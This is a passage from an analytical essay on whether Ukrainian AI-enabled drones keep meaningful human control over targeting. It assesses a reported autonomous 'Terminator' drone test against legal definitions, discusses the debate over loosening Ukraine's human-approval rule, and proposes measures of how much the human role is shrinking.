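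The account of the reported test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched for and attacked targets. According to him, they had no link to their operators and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

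This account is the only public evidence. Because the drones sent back no video, nobody on the Ukrainian side watched them choose or hit anything. The later flights could show dead soldiers and a damaged truck, but artillery or piloted drones might have hit them on such a busy stretch of front. It is also unclear which unit launched the drones, who authorised the test and what the software could recognise. Mako writes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since it officially maintains that it does not field such weapons.

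Later articles make the claim sound firmer than it is. Small Wars Journal's June summary says a manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, although Kokhanovskyy made the claim himself. It also changes "a couple of soldiers" to two.

Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in people believing the story. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, in which people have a role only at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to change its rules. But an embassy event would be a risky place to invent a secret test by his own side. The technology also existed, as the makers of the Saker Scout had described a similar mode in 2023. The claim is plausible, but one interview isn't enough to establish it.

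The results were modest even on Kokhanovskyy's account. If each drone could strike only once, the ten drones hit at most three targets, or 30%. Jajcay's team did better flying by hand, but ten flights are too few for a reliable comparison, since three hits would be consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Still, one academic who commented to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved was more effective militarily, according to Tom's Hardware. That might help explain why the test was not repeated.

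### How the standards would treat the test

If the account is true, the drones were autonomous weapons under paragraph 25, because they could kill and they identified, selected and engaged targets without an operator stepping in. The planners chose where the attack would take place, but they didn't choose the soldiers or the truck as targets. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, calls the area a "geofenced kill zone", meaning that the drones would attack only inside a boundary on a map. Setting that boundary, like drawing the box for the tank search, doesn't amount to choosing a specific target.

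The order apparently didn't name a type of target, which would make it even broader than "any tank in this box". Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that the planners had a particular group of soldiers in mind.

Directive 3000.09 leads to the same classification, and none of its exemptions covers an attack on soldiers. An American version would still have needed the senior review, even if the mission was called a test. The developers of these drones apparently tested them on people, whereas the directive calls for realistic testing before a weapon is fielded.

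Whether the attack was under meaningful human control again depends on what the planners knew about the area, which is unclear. Even if they had good reason to expect only Russian soldiers there, the attack would fail Moyes's intervention condition. It would also fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, unless the software could recognise surrender and injury. Because the drones targeted people, it would also be the kind of attack that the ICRC wants a treaty to ban.

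If the weapon kills everything it sees, as Kokhanovskyy said, it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, medics or the wounded, so using it would be lawful only where the users had good reason to expect none of those people. Additional Protocol I also forbids ordering that there be no survivors, but a developer's boast at a press event isn't an order to a drone crew. Kokhanovskyy may also have been exaggerating, and the software may have attacked only things it recognised as soldiers or military vehicles. Investigators would need the mission settings to tell.

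The test would have broken Ukraine's rule if the rule already applied in mid-2024 and covered attacks on the ground, but both conditions are uncertain. The 2026 reports describe the ministry's current rules, which it may have introduced later, perhaps because of tests like this one. The ministry may also have allowed exceptions for experiments.

### How close such drones are to regular use

At the Kyiv Security Forum on 23 April 2026, Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office and former military intelligence chief, made the most prominent statement that such drones were coming. The official summary, *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (Office of the President of Ukraine, 2026), reports that Ukraine had already developed drones "capable of independently identifying targets and maneuvering" and needed to scale up the technology.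 UNITED24 Media (2026) quoted Budanov more fully, including his conviction that these drones would "soon become a surprise for the enemy".

Budanov spoke of identifying targets, not of selecting or engaging them, so his statement falls well short of announcing autonomous weapons. The software on the Azov pilots' screens already identifies possible targets, and lock-on drones already manoeuvre by themselves. Budanov may have meant drones that also choose their targets, but this isn't clear from his wording.

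The timing is vague too. About three weeks later, Budanov told The Times that Ukraine had prototypes of "smart" autonomous drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Smart autonomous drones will define future wars* (2026). Having prototypes in May is hard to reconcile with regular use in April. Tsvok expected a battlefield of coordinated smart weapons within three to five years. The Cipher Brief also reports that full autonomy is rare and that most systems use software to get through jamming or finish an attack, not to select targets.

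Budanov wanted the technology because he thought Ukraine and Russia had both reached the limit of their current methods of controlling drones, so building more of the same would not solve the problem.

### The argument over loosening the rule

Other officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule, according to Tom's Hardware. Supporters of a change mostly argue that Ukraine needs it to survive, because Russia has more soldiers and resources. Tsvok told the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival", but was defending faster decisions in general, not weapons without human approval. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, has warned that Ukraine must win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027, Euromaidan Press reported. If Russia has such weapons first, a Ukrainian brigade that must wait for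 a pilot's approval could lose to them.

The shortage of soldiers strengthens this argument, but much of the relief so far has come from automation that still lets people choose the targets. CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, and that soldiers can learn to use them in half an hour to a day. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Ukraine can therefore take many soldiers out of danger without letting a machine choose whom to kill, though it still needs operators.

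Removing human approval helps most when the link fails before anyone has found a target, or when targets arrive faster than people can check them. Kokhanovskyy's interceptor battery illustrates the second case. If 64 attack drones approach at once and one operator needs three seconds to check each, the last check finishes after 192 seconds. By then, a drone flying at 50 metres a second has covered 9.6 kilometres, and a jet-powered one flying at 150 metres a second has covered almost 29. Eight operators could finish in 24 seconds, but Ukraine is short of people. This is a strong case for letting interceptors choose among uncrewed aircraft in closed airspace, but it gives little support to letting drones hunt soldiers.

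The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) makes a broader proposal from outside Ukraine. It declares the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" because of the war, and would instead make commanders responsible for choosing which program a drone runs and where it may run it. Commanders would then be responsible for a decision they really make, and the approach could work in an open field that a crew has just watched. But a map can't show that a soldier inside the permitted area has put up their hands, or that a farmer has driven into the area since the map was drawn.

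Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He also expects any country facing an existential threat to use whatever means it can. The pressure on operators is a good reason to distrust quick approvals, but it doesn't follow that Ukraine should stop requiring human approval. The ministry could instead give operators more time and better pictures, at least when the target isn't about to hit them.

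The best case for keeping the rule is partly military. Software that cannot reliably tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one will sometimes attack its own side, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. Syrskyi's warning about mistakes therefore applies even apart from the law. Human approval also catches errors nobody thought to test for, such as those caused by a new kind of decoy or a Ukrainian unit that has moved forward since the crew planned the mission.

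When a pilot approves each target, investigators also have someone to question and often some footage to check. Mako points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator log, so investigators would struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. Ukraine would also find it hard to defend itself against a false accusation.

Ukraine also depends on allies who care about human control of weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence helps to fund Tsvok's centre, and Tsvok described such relationships as both politically and militarily significant. Britain has long promised that people will control its own weapons. Allies might accept interceptors that choose among Shaheds on their own, but drones that kill every soldier they find would be much harder to justify. If Ukraine's defence ministry relaxes its rule, it could permit such interceptors and still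 forbid drones that target soldiers this way, and it should publish the text so that others can tell what it allows.

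## Whether the human role is shrinking without any line being crossed

Even if Ukraine keeps requiring human approval for strikes, the people who approve them could decide less and less. The table compares the results for each kind of tool under the three standards.

| Tool and use | Paragraph 25 | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition software in Delta, with people checking its marks | Outside | Not covered | Usually present, if people look beyond the marks |
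| Boxes on a strike pilot's screen; pilot approves one | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Depends on what the pilot can see |
| Lock-on from close range at a target the pilot recognises | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Present under most versions |
| Lock-on from far away at a vague shape | Outside if the shape is one object | Semi-autonomous, with doubtful human judgement | Weak or absent |
| Drone sent after one pictured object, or a group people have seen | Outside, or probably so | Semi-autonomous, or probably so | Depends on the age of the information |
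| Search by target type | Inside | Autonomous | Possible in a short search of a watched field; absent on a busy road |
| Interceptor or turret that picks out attack drones itself | Probably outside if it can select only uncrewed aircraft | Autonomous, sometimes exempt from senior review | Fairly easy to keep |

Both definitions depend mainly on who picked the target, so they give the same result for most rows. They differ over interceptors because only paragraph 25 requires that a weapon be able to kill. They can also differ over a drone with both a lock-on mode and a search mode, because the directive classifies the weapon as a whole.

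A drone can fall outside both definitions even when its operator lacks meaningful control, as when the operator locks on to a distant target. It can also meet both definitions while under meaningful control, as when it briefly searches a field the operator is watching. An armed force could therefore become careless about locking on to targets without changing how anyone classifies its drones. That could also matter under a treaty. The ICRC called paragraph 25 of the July draft the foundation for all the provisions that followed it, so a weapon outside that paragraph would presumably escape those provisions too.

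### From judging a target to approving it

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a contributed essay on front-line practice in Ukraine, raises the possibility that armies keep human approval in name after the conditions that made it meaningful have gone. This could happen through a series of small changes, as in the example of the pilot and the truck:

1. The pilot finds the truck, recognises it, chooses it and steers the drone into it.
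2. An update lets software fly the last 300 metres.
3. A later version can lock on from 2,000 metres, and the pilot begins to commit the drone without a close look.
4. Recognition software marks vehicles in the video. The pilot stops searching the picture and just checks the marks.
5. The unit is short of people, so the pilot now supervises ten drones and has a few seconds for each mark.
6. A new setting lets a drone attack the best match if the link fails before the pilot has answered.

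Through step 5, a person still picks every target, so paragraph 25 doesn't cover the attacks and the drones remain semi-autonomous. Step 6 removes the pilot's click, which makes the drones autonomous weapons under both definitions. But by then the pilot is doing so little that the change may hardly affect which vehicles the drones hit, and the crew may think of it as one more update.

Locking on from farther away and relying on the software's marks do more harm together than separately. A pilot who locks on from far away can still rely on having searched the road and identified the truck, and one who relies on the software's marks can still check them from 200 metres. A pilot who does both knows only that the software has labelled something "truck".

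Supervising more drones also quickly reduces the time a pilot has for each one. Jajcay's team needed about fifteen minutes for a strike in good conditions. A pilot who spent those fifteen minutes supervising ten drones would have an average of 90 seconds for each, or 30 seconds with thirty drones. If ten drones all found vehicles within the same 20 seconds, the pilot would have two seconds for each.

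Each change has a good military reason, such as jamming, poor eyesight at the end of a long shift, or a shortage of pilots. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that incentives like these will completely replace human targeting. Whether they do depends largely on how crews and their units use the time the software saves. If the software flies the last stretch while the pilot studies the target, human judgement improves. It gets worse if the pilot uses the time to attack more targets, or if the unit uses it to manage with fewer pilots.

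### What has changed so far

The strongest evidence is for an increase in the distance at which drones can lock on to targets. CSIS reported that the range at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. NORDA's lock-on range had grown fivefold by summer 2025. But these ranges are the most the equipment allows, and a pilot can always lock on from closer. When WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law test a drone against an old Lada near Kyiv in August 2025, a company employee told the pilot to try from 200 metres.

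Official buying plans favour more automation. In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports military technology, tested guidance modules from seven companies. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, "detect and acquire" a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Six companies' drones hit the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, and the ministry recommended those companies' products for procurement.

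That was not a demanding standard, since a module that hits half the time would pass half the time. A module also earned no credit for leaving the wrong vehicle alone. It is unclear whether the pilot or the drone selected the target. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) describes the drone as acquiring it "independently". If the pilot had already picked the vehicle on screen, this was ordinary lock-on; otherwise, the companies were demonstrating a search for a target. The ministry gave its usual assurance that a human decides to carry out the strike, but that could be true in both cases, because a person who launches a drone to look for a vehicle has also decided to carry out a strike.

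The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gave no starting figure, so if the total number of strikes stayed the same, the share with AI guidance could have risen from 1% to 10% or from 5% to 50%. The ministry's stated goal is to spread the technology as widely as possible. LB.ua counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI drones, and 46 AI products on the state marketplace where units can get equipment. In April the defence minister, Fedorov, said that 80% of resources would go to products that battlefield data had shown to be effective, according to Odessa Journal's *A new type of FPV drone has been tested in Ukraine*. This is a sensible way to buy weapons, but a hit is much easier to record than a pilot's correct decision to call off a strike, so the data may favour tools that make attacking easier over tools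 that help people refuse to attack.

Software also proposes more of the targets. The Cipher Brief essay cites a 2024 figure of up to 12,000 detections a week by Avengers and asks when tired analysts will begin to "rubber-stamp" them. At five minutes per detection, 25 people working 40 hours a week could review them all. The danger is greater when many detections arrive at once. If an offensive produced 600 in an hour and ten analysts were on duty, each would have a minute per detection. The essay says observers have already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza, but it doesn't say the same of Ukraine and has no figures for how often Ukrainian analysts reject a detection. It makes a good case that the risk is real, but doesn't establish that Ukrainian analysts have stopped using their own judgment.

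The number of drones per operator is rising too. In mid-2025 a pilot struggled to fly more than five at once, Euromaidan Press reported, although Ukrainian forces had already carried out over a hundred missions with Swarmer, software that lets a group of drones decide which of them strikes first. By January 2026 Pasika, a product of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, let one operator manage dozens, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises a New York Times report. Most of those drones may be waiting or on their way at any given moment, so the operator isn't necessarily approving dozens of strikes at once. Sine co-founder Andriy Chulyk told the Kyiv Independent that the company was not heading for full autonomy.

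Even so, Ukraine has strong reasons to keep raising the number. The Cipher Brief essay reports that front-line units are at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Fedorov wants to get operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country. That step needn't weaken human control, and a pilot who isn't under fire may well make better decisions. But the essay gives full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective, and that would weaken human control.

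There is much less evidence that crews are switching on automatic choice. The "Terminator" mode in the reported 2024 test was such a setting, but only one person has described it publicly. In Small Wars Journal, Mako explains that such a setting could fall outside the rules because military institutions write rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and maintain it, and never planned for hardware that gains new abilities through an update a week later. Mako worries that American commanders in a major war would treat removing people as a practical necessity before policymakers had agreed to it.

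Most of the rest is prediction. In 2025 Brave1's head of AI, Max Makarchuk, told Euromaidan Press that Brave1 was already working on the concept of a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. A drone could operate without that connection by locking onto a target before losing the link or by searching for targets itself. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). The clearest sign of present change is in air defence. The Cipher Brief essay describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor, as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's reported rule, unless the rule has exceptions or crews don't use Octopus as its designers intended.

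### When practice sets the standard

These changes might matter even if nobody breaks a rule. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that international norms form through practice as well as deliberation. When armed forces develop, test and use a weapon in a particular way, they help establish what counts as appropriate, whether or not anyone has debated it. Bode and Huelss criticise existing theories for concentrating on deliberation, in which campaigners typically propose a standard, states debate it, and the standard then guides what states do.

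Bode and Huelss apply this to human control in a later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*. They argue that weapons already in service have gradually set standards for how much control is "meaningful", while the United Nations talks have made little progress. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, they reason that practice is more likely to shape norms on the use of force because international law doesn't settle what those norms will be and development has outpaced regulation. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* extends the argument to remote warfare, where it finds precedents for gradually giving up meaningful control.

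The main evidence comes from air defence. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) concludes that decades of using automated air defences led people to accept an unspoken norm about how operators and machines should work together. That norm began to form before states started discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014. The study draws on a catalogue of 28 systems and on well-known failures, including Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 (Bode 2021).

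Some arguments in Geneva fit this account well. Singapore's delegate used air defence to argue against requiring that people be able to intervene throughout an attack. Several states rejected a rule about the moment of engagement because missiles they already owned couldn't meet it. In effect, they treated existing military practice as a limit on what a new rule could demand. Ukrainian drones could become a precedent in the same way, since neither the American directive nor the Geneva drafts set a minimum level of control. If thousands of crews routinely lock on from two kilometres, officials elsewhere can cite this as evidence that the practice is normal.

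But to show that practice has lowered a standard, researchers have to know how much control people expected before, and the early FPV pilots left little systematic record of how carefully they looked. Common practice doesn't always become the accepted standard, either. Armies routinely used anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century, yet in 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty banning them. Air defence may also be a poor guide to attacks on the ground, where people often have more time to decide.

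### The case that people still decide

Axe found AI drones "everywhere" by July 2026. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War had found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using them at scale. Both had had trouble with machine vision and focused on fibre-optic drones. On that evidence, talk of a vanishing human role was premature, but the finding about scale is now out of date.

The institute's point about who chooses targets has held up better. Its researcher Kateryna Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that automatic decision-making was still missing from the battlefield. A National Guard programmer described what existed as "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that officials still insist that people decide on lethal force, although developers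 warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* agrees with the officials.

Russia may be quicker to remove human approval. The institute's 2025 paper cited a Ukrainian expert who described a Russian drone that flies in groups and selects its own targets without an operator authorising the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, apparently as tests. If the drones work, Ukrainian commanders will find it harder to justify waiting for a pilot to authorise a strike.

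Fibre-optic drones show that technology can also increase the human role. With a cable, a pilot who would have lost the picture 250 metres from the truck keeps it until impact and can turn away at the last second. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who formerly chaired Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that cables had proved far more effective than AI targeting. This is hard to explain on the erosion argument's assumption that armies under pressure will keep handing tasks to software. Ukrainian and Russian forces wanted a way round jamming, and for a time the best one kept a person in control. But cables do not relieve the shortage of pilots, which is now pushing Ukraine towards automation.

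Supporters of lock-on can also argue that it strengthens human control. A hand-flown drone that loses its link may come down anywhere with its explosive, whereas a drone with a good lock flies on to the target the pilot chose. The software may even improve that choice, since CSIS reports that it can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. The argument is convincing for a single strike by a pilot who has looked properly, but less so as a prediction for the whole force, because a unit at half strength will probably use much of the time it saves to fly more drones.

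Navies have used homing torpedoes since 1943, and armies have used fire-and-forget missiles for decades, yet most armed forces have not gone on to let weapons search freely for anything that looks like a tank. The distinction between choosing a target and guiding a weapon to it has survived many improvements in guidance, so there is no reason to think that lock-on must erase it.

This precedent is reassuring, but it applies less well to Ukrainian drones. Unlike these drones, a missile bought in the 1990s couldn't gain a search mode overnight, and missiles were too expensive for one soldier to supervise thirty of them. Bode and Huelss could also reply that the distinction survived partly because people adjusted it, as Directive 3000.09 does for missiles that lock on after launch.

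The evidence so far partly supports the argument that the human role is eroding. Ukrainian pilots are doing less of the flying, and software is doing more of the searching. Some pilots may also be judging targets less carefully, but nobody has published the figures that would show it.

### Which changes the definitions can catch

A capability test should detect one kind of gradual change sooner than an intention test. If an update gives a drone a search mode, the drone's capabilities change as soon as a crew installs it, but its users' intentions may not change for months, and outsiders may never find out when they do. The directive's rules on modified weapons partly offset this weakness of an intention test.

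The capability test in paragraph 25 covers less than it could have. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS had no exception for targets that a person had determined, so its description would have covered a drone with a search mode even if pilots used only lock-on. Under the September wording, a force could install search modes on all its drones, and its attacks would stay outside the description until a crew switched one on.

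If search modes become standard equipment, nearly every drone will be able to choose a target. The stricter wording would then put the same label on careful crews that never use the mode and reckless ones that always do.

Neither test detects longer locks, hurried approvals or more drones per pilot, because a person still picks each target. These are changes of degree, while a definition can only classify a weapon as autonomous or not. Tracking them would require measuring how long locks last, how much time people spend on each approval and how many drones each pilot controls.

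### Measuring the human role

An obvious first measure of the human role is the time a pilot spends on each decision. Timing should start when the pilot first sees the object, not when the software draws a box round it, because a pilot who has watched a truck for ten minutes may need only a second to click on it. Units could also record the distance at which the pilot locked on, when the link failed and how many drones the pilot was supervising. If the average time per target fell from 40 seconds to four as a unit went from one drone per pilot to ten, that would be good evidence that the human role was shrinking.

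Refusals are more informative, but the refusal rate alone can mislead. The Cipher Brief essay proposes treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning, and regularly auditing how often people overrule the software. The invented figures below show why the audits matter. They assume that people refuse only wrong marks.

| Month | Marks | Wrong marks | Refused | Wrong marks approved |
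|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| June, if the software has improved | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| June, if people have stopped looking | 1,000 | 200 | 45 | 155 |

The refusal rate falls from 18% to 4.5% in both June scenarios, but operators still catch nine in ten of the software's mistakes in one and miss most of them in the other. To tell the two apart, auditors need to know which of the software's marks were wrong. They could review a sample of the video with more time and better pictures, or add recordings of tractors and burnt-out wrecks to operators' training and count how many the operators accept as targets.

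Strikes on objects that nobody selected would be the most direct evidence that control had failed. They are also the hardest to count, because a drone that has lost its link sends back no picture, so a second drone has to film the result. A small sample can also miss them. If a unit filmed 200 lock-on strikes and found none on the wrong object, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 750 wrong strikes among 50,000 drones. For drones with a search mode, a log of when the mode was on would help investigators distinguish a tracking error from a target the drone was set to select on its own.

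Ukraine already collects some data on drone attacks, because units have to confirm their kills to earn points for equipment. But a crew earns nothing for recognising a farmer's truck and turning away. If the ministry also asked crews to log the attacks they called off, and why, it would learn more about human judgement than it can by counting hits.

Outside researchers can make some progress without access to these records. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode describes combining informal conversations with public documents, while the research team compares military systems with similar civilian ones with better technical documentation. In air defence, Bode found that serious failures, including attacks on friendly forces, often made people more willing to talk. Ukrainian drones record a great deal of video, but units choose what to release. A journalist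 saw the operator break off the attack just before impact at The Fourth Law's test near Kyiv, but units at the front have much less reason to publish video of a strike that someone called off.
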